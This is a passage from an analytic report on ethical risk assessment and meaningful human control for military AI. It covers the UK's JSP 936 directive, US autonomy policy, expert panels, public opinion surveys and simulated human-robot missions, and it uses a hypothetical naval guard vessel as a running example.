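The level of approval should depend on the residual risk, not the inherent risk. Suppose a guard vessel's risk would be rated severe if it fired on every alarm, but moderate if an officer checked each one. The navy could then approve the vessel without the senior official, who would never have to ask whether one officer can check twelve boats in half an hour. When a team relies more heavily on a safeguard, a less senior person therefore judges whether to rely on it.

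The directive partly remedies this by singling out AI with physical effects, such as weapons, and novel or contentious uses for "special attention". Teams must refer these to the ministry's AI policy unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership", but the wording is unclear about whether this condition applies to weapons. If it does, teams might not refer a weapon with a moderate rating. It would be safer to refer every weapon and to show the approving official both the inherent and the residual rating.

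If serious harm is imminent or already happening, or if there is a catastrophic risk, the directive also requires staff to safely halt development or use until they can manage the risk. A system in service that behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, must be withdrawn until officials at the right level have reviewed it. Meeting these requirements depends on monitoring. Nobody will know that the guard vessel has left its bounds unless someone records how often it nearly fires on fishing boats.

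The assessment offers little to those who think a machine should never select a human target. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and it publishes no list of forbidden systems. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that any given concept could be made acceptable. An objection based on dignity, such as Heyns's, would have to overcome that presumption in every case.

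### The toolkit

The directive is Part 1 of the policy. Part 2 is the "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit", according to *Supporting Resources*, a page on the website for a set of AI ethics playing cards that the ministry recommends to development teams. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the toolkit explains how ethical considerations may raise or lower familiar risks, such as those to health and safety, money and reputation. It also covers new risks that a team must balance against the system's benefits.

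Treating ethics as an influence on familiar risks is practical because project managers already have registers and meetings for those risks. The drawback is that a reputational risk is a risk to the ministry, not to the people its weapons might harm. If a navy wrongly sinks a fishing boat, its reputation suffers more if a journalist finds out, but the crew suffers the same harm either way. A team that rates impact should therefore record who is affected.

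### From principles to guidance

Turning a principle such as "responsibility" into a form that an engineer can fill in requires further choices. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (2024), Alexander Blanchard, Christopher Thomas and Mariarosaria Taddeo argue that defence organisations have moved from principles to guidance without first working out the ethical requirements that the guidance should meet. They identify five choices, each with trade-offs: which model of a system's life cycle to use, whom to involve, what accountability is supposed to achieve, what audits to require, and how to make systems transparent and traceable.

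JSP 936 doesn't prescribe a life cycle, so a team developing personnel software and one developing a drone can each work in a way that suits their project, but their assessments are harder to compare. Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence must submit a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. Large or risky projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent ethics check, but neither is mandatory. The ethics manager may also hold another job, such as safety or quality manager.

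Traceability is especially difficult when several systems contribute to one attack. Each AI use case gets its own rating, so a program that sorts intelligence reports might be rated minor even though its output later shapes a list of targets. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), members of the ministry's outside ethics panel raised this problem in December 2025. They thought that AI used well before the targeting decision could have an invisible but significant influence on it, and suggested that future doctrine could track where different systems had informed smaller steps. The directive requires teams to consider effects that emerge between connected systems, but a team can do that only if it knows which other systems use its system's output.

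### Box-ticking and self-assessment

A team can complete every part of these assessments without changing anything about its system. The people who know the system best usually want it approved. Under the British scheme, they also have a reason to rate its risk no higher than moderate, since a major rating sends the system to a committee outside their own organisation. They can underrate the risk without lying if, for example, they are unsure whether a safeguard will work nine times in ten or six times in ten and optimistically assume nine.

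As part of the ministry's answer, each organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that it has proper assurance, and senior leaders must keep evidence for their decisions about risk. The directive also calls for a culture in which people of any rank feel safe to raise problems. But the ministry also worries that safeguards could slow development too much, so its policy is to manage risks at the lowest appropriate level. In *Laying the Groundwork*, the Army similarly warns that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic".

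More paperwork wouldn't solve box-ticking and might make it worse. A better test is whether assessments change decisions. The procedure is working if a navy's files show that teams doubled a warning distance, dropped a firing mode or abandoned a project because of what they found, and it probably isn't if every design stays the same. The Australian case can't be tested this way because the system was imagined and had no design to change, but going through the topics repeatedly did reveal risks that the analyst had not seen at first.

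An independent assessor would help most with the ratings of safeguards. For the guard vessel, the assessor could ask what evidence the team has that officers recognise nine civilian boats in ten, and what the rating would be if they recognised only six in ten.

### Trade-offs against military effectiveness

When ethical risks conflict with operational effectiveness, JSP 936 requires the Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that the organisation identifies and manages the risks of the trade-off. The directive sets no limit on how much ethical risk a military advantage can justify.

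Responsible development often produces more robust and effective systems, so defence ministries usually argue that ethics and military effectiveness conflict less than they seem to. A classifier that mistakes fishing boats for attackers, for example, wastes ammunition and exposes the vessel's position, and officers will stop trusting it. But setting its alarm threshold still means trading the fishermen's safety against the sailors', and a general commitment to both ethics and effectiveness doesn't help anyone choose the setting.

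Members of the ethics panel wanted the updated policy to put some emphasis on the ethical risks of *not* using AI. This is a fair point, because the guard vessel may kill fewer people than a boat with a frightened young crew and a machine gun. But to compare them honestly, the team has to measure the crew's performance as well as the vessel's. The directive suggests that it may be appropriate to show that an AI system is "globally at least equivalent" to what it replaces. As with risk scores, the team should make this comparison separately for sailors and fishermen.

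Blanchard, the panel's guest speaker, argued that a false output from decision-support software does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Safeguards should therefore ensure that users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. Panel members also wanted ways for people to disagree with the machine. An assessor could check this by counting the steps an officer has to take to reject a recommendation and the steps to accept it.

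### What outsiders can check

By October 2025, 17 organisations within the Ministry of Defence had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry nevertheless described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Every organisation said in its statement that its greatest difficulty was a shortage of suitably qualified staff. Turning policy into usable guidance for specific systems was an "ongoing task". According to its cover note, the directive is in many respects an ideal end state, and teams that can't yet comply should plan how they will.

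These admissions are credible because the ministry had little reason to exaggerate its problems. The favourable judgements deserve more caution. For example, the ministry concludes that each organisation's handling of AI ethics is appropriate to the risks it holds, but it bases this on the organisations' own statements about themselves. The published report does not give the number of assessments, their ratings, or how many projects were changed or halted as a result. It describes advice from academics and industry, but no consultation with people a system might harm. The ministry also promises in it to act on "the report's recommendations" without listing them.

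An outside study of how the UK defence directive JSP 936 works in realistic settings found eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence, human-AI interaction and ethical considerations, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The study concluded that the directive is a sound foundation but still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

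Campaigners are harsher about the ministry's requirement for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls this policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The group was responding to contracts for 26 companies to develop software that supports the British Army's targeting decisions. Its director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will inevitably lead to more civilian casualties.

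Under the directive, a team must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable for every agreed context of use. In principle, this answers the charge of vagueness by giving the phrase a definite meaning for each system. But that meaning is in project documents that outsiders can't read, so Drone Wars is right that the public can't tell how the policy works. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, also criticises secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and for transparency about implementation.

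Some testing is already formally compulsory. For example, teams must keep separate data for training, testing and verifying a machine-learning system. But they may depart from requirements they can't meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. Unless the ministry discloses these departures, nobody outside it can tell how often they happen.

The ministry replies that it will be as open as security permits, and it publishes the directive, the progress report and the minutes of its ethics panel. These documents are good evidence of which rules and posts exist, but they can't show that an assessment ever kept a dangerous weapon out of service. A ministry could provide some of that evidence without revealing how a weapon works, by publishing how many assessments received each rating and how many led to a change. It could also release a full assessment of a research system, as Australia did.

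The ethics panel sees draft policies and real cases that the public does not, but it meets rarely. It held its eleventh meeting in December 2025, four years after the ministry set it up and ten months after the tenth meeting. At the eleventh meeting, members asked to meet more often, and officials discussed updating the 2022 policy on responsible AI. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026 because the ministry had committed to reviewing it at least every two years.

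### The United States

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the British phrase, this lets the amount of human involvement vary with the circumstances. The directive puts more weight on who reviews a weapon. Unless a weapon falls into an exempt category, such as certain defensive systems that an operator supervises, senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. This avoids one weakness of the British scheme, because the type of weapon triggers the review and a project team can't escape it by rating its own safeguards highly.

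According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), the directive doesn't define which software updates are "substantial" enough to require a new validation, or how often a weapon that keeps learning needs one. Suppose engineers retrain the guard vessel's classifier every month with new pictures. No single update changes much, but after a year the classifier may treat boats with outboard motors quite differently from the version that officials approved. One solution would be to compare each update with the approved version instead of the previous one, using a fixed set of test boats.

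In November 2023, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a Responsible AI Toolkit for AI projects in general. It guides teams through a series of assessments, from the first plans to monitoring after deployment, and links these to further tools. Its use was voluntary, so its existence doesn't show how many teams used it.

How the Pentagon buys software largely determines whether such advice reaches a project. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the department's main route for acquiring software by working through hypothetical purchases, including an AI system for targeting. It found that the department often had suitable controls for AI in principle but did not consistently build them into the documents that guide a purchase. The core documents didn't yet fully include the checks that the targeting system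 would need throughout its life to succeed.

In that situation, officials need to know already what to ask for. If they don't, they are likely to depend on local expertise or on the contractor's own approach. An official buying the guard vessel might ask for 95% accuracy, and the contractor could meet that target on a test set with no crowded boats and no fishermen emptying buckets over the side. The official could prevent this by writing those cases into the contract, but would first have to learn about them from someone who knows the waters.

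## Interviews, surveys and deliberation panels

Methods for finding out which values people see at stake in a weapon differ in how much the researcher prompts them. In an open interview, people describe the weapon in their own terms and may raise values that nobody had listed. But people who know a subject well may not think to mention what an official most needs to hear. A survey with fixed questions rarely reveals new values, but it can reach thousands of people.

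### Eight systems, three at a time

The psychologist George Kelly proposed the *repertory grid* in 1955 as a way to find out what distinctions people make without suggesting any to them. The interviewer presents three things and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. Given a cat, a dog and an elephant, someone might answer that the cat and the dog make suitable pets. Suitability as a pet is then one of that person's *constructs*, a scale with opposite poles.

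Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) used the technique in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* to find out what experts mean by human control. They interviewed 12 people from Australia or the Netherlands for two hours each: four engineers or AI researchers, four specialists in human factors (how people work with equipment), three philosophers and one military expert. The experts compared eight systems, three at a time. The eight systems were a car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone, a munition that circles until it detects a particular radar, a small drone that kills a person whose face it recognises, a robot that takes written instructions, a humanoid robot teammate, a computer virus that attacks one type of machine, and software that spreads false stories on social media. Each expert then rated all eight from 1 to 5 on every construct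 they had named.

The interviews produced 156 constructs. The researchers sorted 111 of them under 17 common headings, most often autonomy, destructiveness and the timing of control. Another 26 each came from only one expert, and the meaning of the rest was unclear. None of the 17 headings came up in all 12 interviews. For each pair of experts, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of constructs both had used by the number either had used. The average was 0.18. Two experts who used ten constructs each and shared three would score about the same (3/17). The figure probably overstates the disagreement, since an expert who doesn't mention lethality in two hours may still think it important.

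In general, the experts' ratings agreed more about what a weapon does than about how far to trust it or how morally sensitive its use is. For each heading, the researchers measured how much the ratings of each system varied (the standard deviation) and averaged this over the eight systems. Variation was small for lethality (0.5) and the timing of control (0.7). It was larger for trust, moral sensitivity and the need for training (1.4 each), and largest for whether the machine was part of a team (2.1). The last figure is based on only three sets of ratings, but it is close to the maximum of about 2.3, which means that the ratings of a single system were often at opposite ends of the scale.

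Differences between the disciplines are harder to identify because the paper doesn't break the results down by discipline. One military expert is also too few to show whether soldiers think differently from philosophers.

The researchers supplied one scale themselves, from morally permissible to morally wrong. On average, the experts rated the software that spreads false stories as the most wrong, and an analyst who looked only for lethal force would have missed it. They rated the face-recognising drone as the next worst. Individual ratings of the systems varied widely. Some experts condemned the drone because they thought its face recognition was unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and the munition that attacks radars. The experts also disagreed about the robots that work closely with people. Some found them more acceptable because people stay involved, and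 others worried that loosely worded instructions could hide an immoral order.

The researchers used the common headings to draw a *design map* with three layers: mission requirements, choices open to the engineer, and consequences of those choices. Lines between the layers mark dependencies. For example, a system that must stay hidden can send few radio signals, so it has to act more on its own, and its operator is less involved in real time. If the frigate's captain wanted the guard vessel to be hard to detect, the map would show that this affects the watch officer's awareness, but not how much awareness the officer needs to recognise a fishing boat.

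### Ranking the options twice

Deliberation panels can show how people respond to each other's reasons, which separate interviews can't. In *value deliberation*, participants rank several options, discuss the values behind them, and rank them again. Verdiesen and Dignum (2023), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, tried this with experts on autonomous weapons. They invited 33 experts, and the 14 who responded formed two online panels of six and eight. The participants included staff of the Dutch defence ministry, researchers, policymakers, and people from industry and a non-governmental organisation.

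In the scenario, soldiers are clearing bombs from a road while an armed autonomous aircraft protects them. It detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. The procedure was as follows:

1. Before the session, participants read the scenario, wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each option, and ranked the options from most to least acceptable.
2. During the session, they marked which values on a list of 16 were relevant to each option, and whether the option promoted or threatened them.
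3. They discussed these values as a group.
4. They ranked the options again and talked about whether their order had changed.

| What the weapon does | First ranking | Second ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and warns them | 1 | 1 |
| Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Recognises three armed enemies by their faces, with 99% confidence, and asks permission | 3 | 3 |
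| Recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| Recognises the three faces, with 99% confidence, and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
| None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Only the two automatic attacks changed places. Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, but their evidence is thin. They had usable answers from 12 people and no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion. Most participants said they hadn't changed their order or hadn't meant to. The group ranking adds up the places each person gave an option, so if the two attacks' totals were one point apart, a single person who swapped those attacks would reverse their order in the group ranking.

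Both times, the panels ranked every option in which a person decides above every option in which the weapon attacks by itself. This consistency is more informative than what changed. Anyone who found even one option acceptable had reason to rank "none" last, so its last place doesn't mean that the panels accepted automatic attacks.

Participants chose values from a list that the researchers had compiled from earlier studies and a pilot. They picked safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. They also named values that the list lacked, including accuracy, security, human autonomy and the mental and emotional health of the troops. More surprisingly, the list left out necessity as well as distinction and precaution, two of the basic rules on attack.

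Participants in the discussion also interpreted the phrase "99% confidence" differently. Military participants thought that adding it made the weapon seem more reliable. A computer vision expert thought 99% was too uncertain and that the figure made the system harder to understand. If the guard vessel's screen showed a confidence level, the screen's designers and the vessel's watch officer could also interpret it differently.

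### Choosing on a budget

The panel members didn't have to give anything up. When people can call safety, privacy and human control all important without making a trade-off, they may overstate how much each matters to them, which researchers call hypothetical bias. *Participatory value evaluation*, first developed to measure how much citizens value government policies, is meant to prevent this by making participants choose within a limit.

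In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (2024), Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues asked 1,980 Australians to add features to two military machines. The sample was meant to match the population in age, gender and education. Each feature had a price, and the budget covered about a quarter of what was on offer. According to UNSW Canberra, a cost meter showed the effect of each choice. Participants couldn't submit a design that went over budget, and the researchers also asked them to explain their choices in writing.

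The first machine was a mine-clearing submarine that can detonate a mine by itself if its confidence is at least 99%. Participants could pay for more human control, more sensors, more batteries or more parts from Australia and its allies. About 31% bought no extra human control, 61% bought the smallest amount, which required permission when the submarine's confidence was below 99%, and 7% bought more than that.

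The second was a drone that drops bombs and hits the intended target 98% of the time. The most popular features were video recordings of the bombings (40%), an emergency communication system (39%), extra battery power (32%) and human-assisted decisions (28%). A statistical analysis grouped participants who had made similar choices. Nobody in the largest group (58% of participants) chose human-assisted decisions, while almost everyone in another group (19%) did.

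Participants gave some of the reasons for this in their written answers. Many thought the submarine needed little supervision because a mistake deep under water would probably not hurt anyone. They were more worried about the drone, and one wanted a person to make sure the target "isn't a party boat or something". Participants also often cared about getting the machine back.

Participants who left out human control may still value it highly but have thought the price too high, so these results don't show that Australians care little about it. A lower price might have moved it up the list. The researchers worked with experts to set realistic prices, but the ranking still depends on those prices. Some participants also read the options in unexpected ways. One chose the emergency communication system because phones and the internet had failed during bushfires near their home, a reason that has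 little to do with controlling a bomber.

The researchers had suggested video recordings as a way to hold people accountable, but participants more often wanted to use them to settle disputes about what had happened or to improve the drone. Designers need to know the purpose of the recordings because it affects who should receive them. The drone's engineers can keep recordings meant for improving it, but any used for accountability should go to someone independent of the unit that dropped the bomb.

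### A strike near Mosul

A survey experiment can isolate the effect of autonomy by changing only the weapon's autonomy between versions of a story. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) describes a drone that protects a military convoy near Mosul in Iraq. It attacks an approaching car and kills four people, one of them a known insurgent, along with five children playing nearby. In one version a human operates the drone, in another it is autonomous, and in a third it is autonomous and weighs its options before attacking. Respondents rated nine statements from 0 to 100, such as "The actions of the drone respect human dignity."

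The researchers ran the experiment with 239 military and civilian staff of the Dutch defence ministry and with 294 civilians from an online platform.

| Compared with the human-operated drone, the autonomous one received | Defence ministry staff | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respect for human dignity | Lower ratings | Equal ratings |
| Anxiety | Higher ratings | Higher ratings |
| Trust | Lower ratings | Equal ratings |
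| Support | Lower ratings | Lower ratings |
| Blame | Lower ratings | Higher ratings |

Both groups rated the two kinds of drone about equally on harm and fairness. Both saw a difference in anxiety, though Verdiesen and colleagues concede that anxiety is an emotion and not a moral value. They also see common ground in the answers about dignity, but the civilians saw no difference there. The results on blame are hard to interpret because the statement said that "the drone" was to blame. Ministry staff who blamed the human-operated drone may have had its operator in mind. Neither sample was representative, and the researchers warn against comparing the two directly.

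The civilians' answers weaken the case that killing by machine is a special offence against dignity. They don't refute it, since an act can be undignified whether or not people notice, but an analyst can't assume that the public agrees with it.

### Polls of the public

In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 61% of respondents opposed using these weapons and 22% supported it. Amnesty International (2019), a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reported that 66% of the opponents were concerned that the weapons would cross a moral line and 54% that they would be unaccountable. Human Rights Watch (2021), which helped to found the campaign, reported that a later poll in 28 countries found 62% against. The campaign commissioned that poll.

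The Australians in the budget study seemed to take the opposite view. Before they designed anything, 54% said they supported technologies that can detect and strike a target. But the question they answered did not mention lethal force or war, whereas Ipsos asked about lethal weapons that choose and attack targets in war "without human intervention".

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which 9,000 people in nine countries rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from studying satellite pictures to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

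The study also measured whether people objected in principle to machines making decisions about life and death. These objections were almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined (a standardised coefficient of −0.02), but they predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon (−0.17). Believing that AI benefits society predicted support much more strongly in both cases (0.63 and 0.74). People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly *more* supportive of its military uses, perhaps because they expected other countries to build such weapons anyway.

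Opposition to autonomous weapons often depends on how well they work. Of the Australians, 25% opposed autonomous strike technology unless it was better than humans at detecting and striking targets, and only 8% opposed it even then. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large sample of Americans, also found that attitudes depended on how error-prone people thought the weapons were compared with human-operated ones. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended this research to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

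In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two American surveys to separate opposition based on moral conviction from other opposition, and concern about the weapons themselves from concern about their effects. Moral conviction was common, even though some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A navy that halved its vessel's error rate might therefore satisfy some critics without changing the views of others.

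### What stated values can show

The wording of a survey question can affect the answers. In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Millar and Moon (2015) warned against questions that stir up emotions or make robots seem human. According to *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a survey of future Australian officers, the first American poll on the subject used leading and highly emotive terms. Analysts should therefore give more weight to patterns that hold across different wordings, such as the particular unease about lethal force without human oversight, than to any single percentage.

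Researchers can also infer what people value from their choices instead of asking them directly. In a *conjoint* experiment, they randomly vary several features of an imagined system and see which ones change people's answers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used this design to study what shapes trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The method makes it harder for officers to give the answer that sounds best, but they are still judging a description at a desk. Researchers try to overcome this limit by holding values workshops with soldiers in virtual reality.

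Majority opinion also doesn't settle what is right. If most people in the frigate's country wanted it to fire at the slightest suspicion, the fishermen would have just as strong a claim to protection. Surveys and panels are more useful for finding issues the designers missed, such as recovering a lost machine or the troops' mental health, and for learning which groups disagree about them.

### Whose values count

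Researchers and pollsters rarely question the people most likely to see these weapons used near their homes. Verdiesen and colleagues set their story near Mosul, but their samples came from northwest Europe and the United States, and they acknowledge that the study takes a Western view. Human Rights Watch (2019) lists 26 countries for the Ipsos poll, including Israel, Russia and Turkey but not Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine or Yemen. Jungherr and colleagues note that they did not survey the public in any active conflict zone.

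One defence of consulting a country's own citizens is that its armed forces act on their behalf. Boshuijzen-van Burken writes that the use of military technology rests on a mandate that states and their societies delegate. This is a good reason to ask Australians about Australian weapons, but it doesn't address who may die from them. The budget study, funded by an Australian defence research programme, recommends repeating the exercise in countries that are Australia's strategic or military partners. That would reveal disagreements between allies but still leave out people who live where the drones are used.

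Verdiesen and Dignum left out panels of laypeople because they thought these would provide no additional qualitative data. But they also write that laypeople might well rank the options differently and choose different values, which is a strong reason to include them.

Some critics of autonomous weapons appeal to the *Martens Clause*, which places people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. The clause dates from 1899 and also appears in the 1977 protocol that contains the rules on attack. Verdiesen and colleagues note that the philosopher Peter Asaro has suggested autonomous weapons may violate those dictates. The clause doesn't limit conscience to the citizens of the state that owns the weapon, so it gives a reason to count the views of people in Mosul as well as in The Hague.

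It is less clear how to establish what the public conscience dictates. Critics who rely on the Ipsos poll, in which 61% were opposed, also have to explain the milder answers that Jungherr and colleagues received. If conscience means a considered judgement rather than a first reaction, a panel that has heard both sides is better evidence than a poll, but the panels so far have consisted of a few experts.

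Verdiesen and Dignum propose online deliberation sessions, open to participants worldwide, before the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In 2023, the Asser Institute, a research institute in The Hague, tried a simpler approach with an anonymous online survey, open to anyone, on values for military AI. Both methods require an internet connection, which people in a war zone may not have. An open survey also mostly attracts people who already follow the subject, and people under occupation may be afraid to answer.

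These obstacles are smaller for the guard vessel because the fishermen have a cooperative and a harbour. The navy could give them the Australian design task with options that matter to them, such as a smaller exclusion zone, a signal lamp, a longer warning or an officer who speaks their language. It would have to let them add their own options, since only they know which ones the navy has overlooked.

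## Simulated missions and controlled experiments

Simulated missions reveal some problems that interviews and surveys miss, because people have to work with the machine instead of just saying what they think they want from it. A soldier may tell an interviewer that a person should approve everything a robot does, then find during a simulated mission that the requests for approval are constant.

### Eight soldiers with robot dogs

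The TNO researchers who proposed moral risk analysis tested parts of their method in a project for the Dutch defence ministry. Van Diggelen and colleagues chose a dog-shaped robot similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot. It had cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers, but no weapons, because the ministry did not plan to arm such robots. The researchers gave it the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. It could find its own way and recognise objects without constant supervision, but it couldn't cope with surprises as well as a person can.

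The mission takes place in the fictional country of Maresland, where a UN-backed force is trying to restore peace during a violent separatist campaign. An explosion hits a block of flats, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers and tries to prevent a second attack. Each team has three soldiers on foot and five robots.

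The researchers could name some moral risks before anyone took part: harm to civilians from a second attack or a slow rescue, invasion of privacy, and danger to the troops. They gave the robots no software for making moral judgements so that the soldiers would face the dilemmas themselves.

Eight soldiers then walked through the scenario on a treadmill in virtual reality. A week later they returned for a values workshop, where they went through it again step by step. The two sessions produced several issues that were not among the risks named at the start, and most of them led to requirements for the next round of design:

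| What the soldiers pointed out | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Human control matters, but approving many of a robot's actions is too much work | Limit communication, for example by making more decisions in advance |
| They didn't know what a robot was doing once it was out of sight, and couldn't be sure that a robot they saw wasn't hostile | Show where the robots are and what they are doing |
| A robot can't arrest anyone, and an enemy who spots one knows that troops are near | Keep robots and soldiers together |
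| A covert mission needs silence | Don't use the robots on such missions |
| Missions rarely go to plan | Let robots decide when and how to carry out instructions prepared for what-if cases |

Some of these requirements conflict. A screen showing what five robots are doing takes up a soldier's attention, so it may add to the workload that the first requirement is meant to reduce. Keeping robots and soldiers together gives up one of the main reasons for having robots, which is to send them where soldiers would be in danger. The last requirement gives the robot some freedom to interpret its orders, and under the TNO framework, a robot that does this is starting to make decisions rather than just carry them out.

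The soldiers also noticed that the robot's camera would be only about 70 cm above the ground, compared with about 180 cm for a standing person's eyes. Suppose a victim is lying behind a sofa that is 60 cm high and two metres away. A soldier looking over the sofa can see the floor starting one metre behind it, but the robot can see the floor only starting twelve metres behind it, which in most flats is beyond the wall. If the robot reports that the room is empty, the soldiers may leave the victim there. Van Diggelen and colleagues list no requirement about this, though a taller mast or a rule that robots must walk round furniture might help.

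At the workshop, the soldiers named the values they saw in the mission, and the researchers arranged these in a value map with three layers:

- *Mission*: justice, peace, the safety and health of citizens and troops, good relations with the population, privacy, speed and care.
- *Robot*: effectiveness, accuracy, reliability, and behaviour that soldiers can follow and understand.
- *Working together*: trust, knowledge, agency, training, responsibility and accountability.

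The discussion of these values was more informative than the list. On the choice between the troops' safety and the citizens', one soldier said that troops who wanted to avoid risk might as well have stayed at home. This view is close to Walzer and Margalit's position on the apartment building in Afghanistan. Another soldier would always put care before speed. The soldiers thought that robots could find victims, measure a heart rate and detect injuries, but they wanted people to remain responsible for deciding who needs help first. They also expected trust in the robots to grow slowly and disappear quickly after a failure.

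A group of eight is large enough to find common problems. If one soldier in five would notice a problem, the chance that at least one of eight notices it is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. For a problem that only one soldier in twenty would notice, the chance is about 34%. But eight people can't show how widespread a view is. If two of them hold it, the share among all soldiers could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

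The study also had no control group. Comparing the soldiers with a second group that held the same workshop without first entering the virtual town would have shown whether the simulation brought out anything extra. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the soldiers would have thought of the low camera just from seeing a photograph of the robot. Nobody in the sessions spoke for the people in the flats, who might have had more to say about a robot entering their homes.

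### Three measures of control

The TNO framework proposes three measures for laboratory tests of this kind:

- *Experienced control* is whether people in the team feel in control. Researchers ask them in interviews and questionnaires.
- *Moral ability* is whether the person deciding has the expertise, time and awareness of the situation to choose well and to understand the moral consequences. Someone who decides in advance must also be able to predict the circumstances accurately enough.
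- *Values evaluation* is whether the team's behaviour matched its members' values. Researchers can't observe values directly, so they may ask the members afterwards whether they found the decisions ethically appropriate.

A team can do well on some of these three measures and badly on others. Suppose the watch officer on the frigate lets twelve boats through after seeing only twelve dots on a screen, and all of them turn out to be fishing boats. The officer felt in control and is pleased with the result, so experienced control and the values evaluation both look good. But moral ability was poor, because the officer had no way to tell a fisherman from an attacker. Moral ability is the most useful measure for a designer, who can time the decision and check what was on the screen without relying on anyone's memory.

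### Moral decisions in a simulated hospital

TNO researchers have studied these measures more systematically with a medical task. van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven health professionals to sort patients during a pandemic. Each patient could go to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home, and there were too few beds. Patients who waited got worse. Each professional handled 16 patients per round while thinking aloud, and the rounds gave the software more and more to do:

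1. The professional worked alone.
2. The software gave advice, and the professional decided.
3. The software took the straightforward patients and passed on the morally difficult ones, such as two equally ill patients competing for one bed. The professional could change this division.
4. The software decided everything, following preferences that the professional had stated earlier. The professional could only watch.

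In the last two rounds, the software gave each patient one to three points for symptoms. It then adjusted the score for up to four preferences about age, profession, gender and children that a professional had stated on a form, adding 0.25 for each one the patient matched and subtracting 0.25 for each one the patient did not. A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, and a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward. The preferences could therefore outweigh the severity of an illness. If a professional had stated all four, a patient with average symptoms who matched them all would score 3 and go to intensive care, while a severely ill patient who matched none would score 2 and go to the ward.

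Five of the seven professionals ranked the advice-only arrangement first, mainly because they felt completely in control. Six ranked full autonomy last, and the seventh would accept it only with the power to overrule the software. When they only watched, they did not feel responsible for the software's decisions, even though it followed the preferences they had given it. The shared arrangement was faster, but most found it hard to keep track of all the patients because the software might fill a bed they were counting on.

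The professionals also tended to trust the software too much. When its advice differed from their own opinion, many saw this as a reason to change their minds. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten people with no medical expertise, who had judged each patient as if beds were unlimited. The software offered explanations that might have prompted some doubt, but the professionals rarely read them. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said. They later rated the explanations as useful, so a designer relying only on a questionnaire would have got the wrong impression.

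Everyone completed the rounds in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the comparison. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) partly avoided this problem in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. They gave a similar task to 21 people without medical training and put the three assisted rounds in random order. They measured whether participants felt in control and whether their decisions followed ethical guidelines and matched their own values.

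Decisions followed the guidelines about 54% of the time. Compliance was highest when the participant and the software divided the patients, and next highest when the software advised. When the software decided everything, compliance was not significantly better than when participants worked alone. Participants also felt less moral burden in that round than in any other, which may mean that they no longer regarded the decisions as theirs.

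The measures themselves had problems:

- *Feeling in control* did not differ significantly between the rounds, even though in one of them participants made no decisions. The researchers concluded that their measures of subjective control could detect the effects of team design, but the differences were in how engaging, believable and morally burdensome participants found the task.
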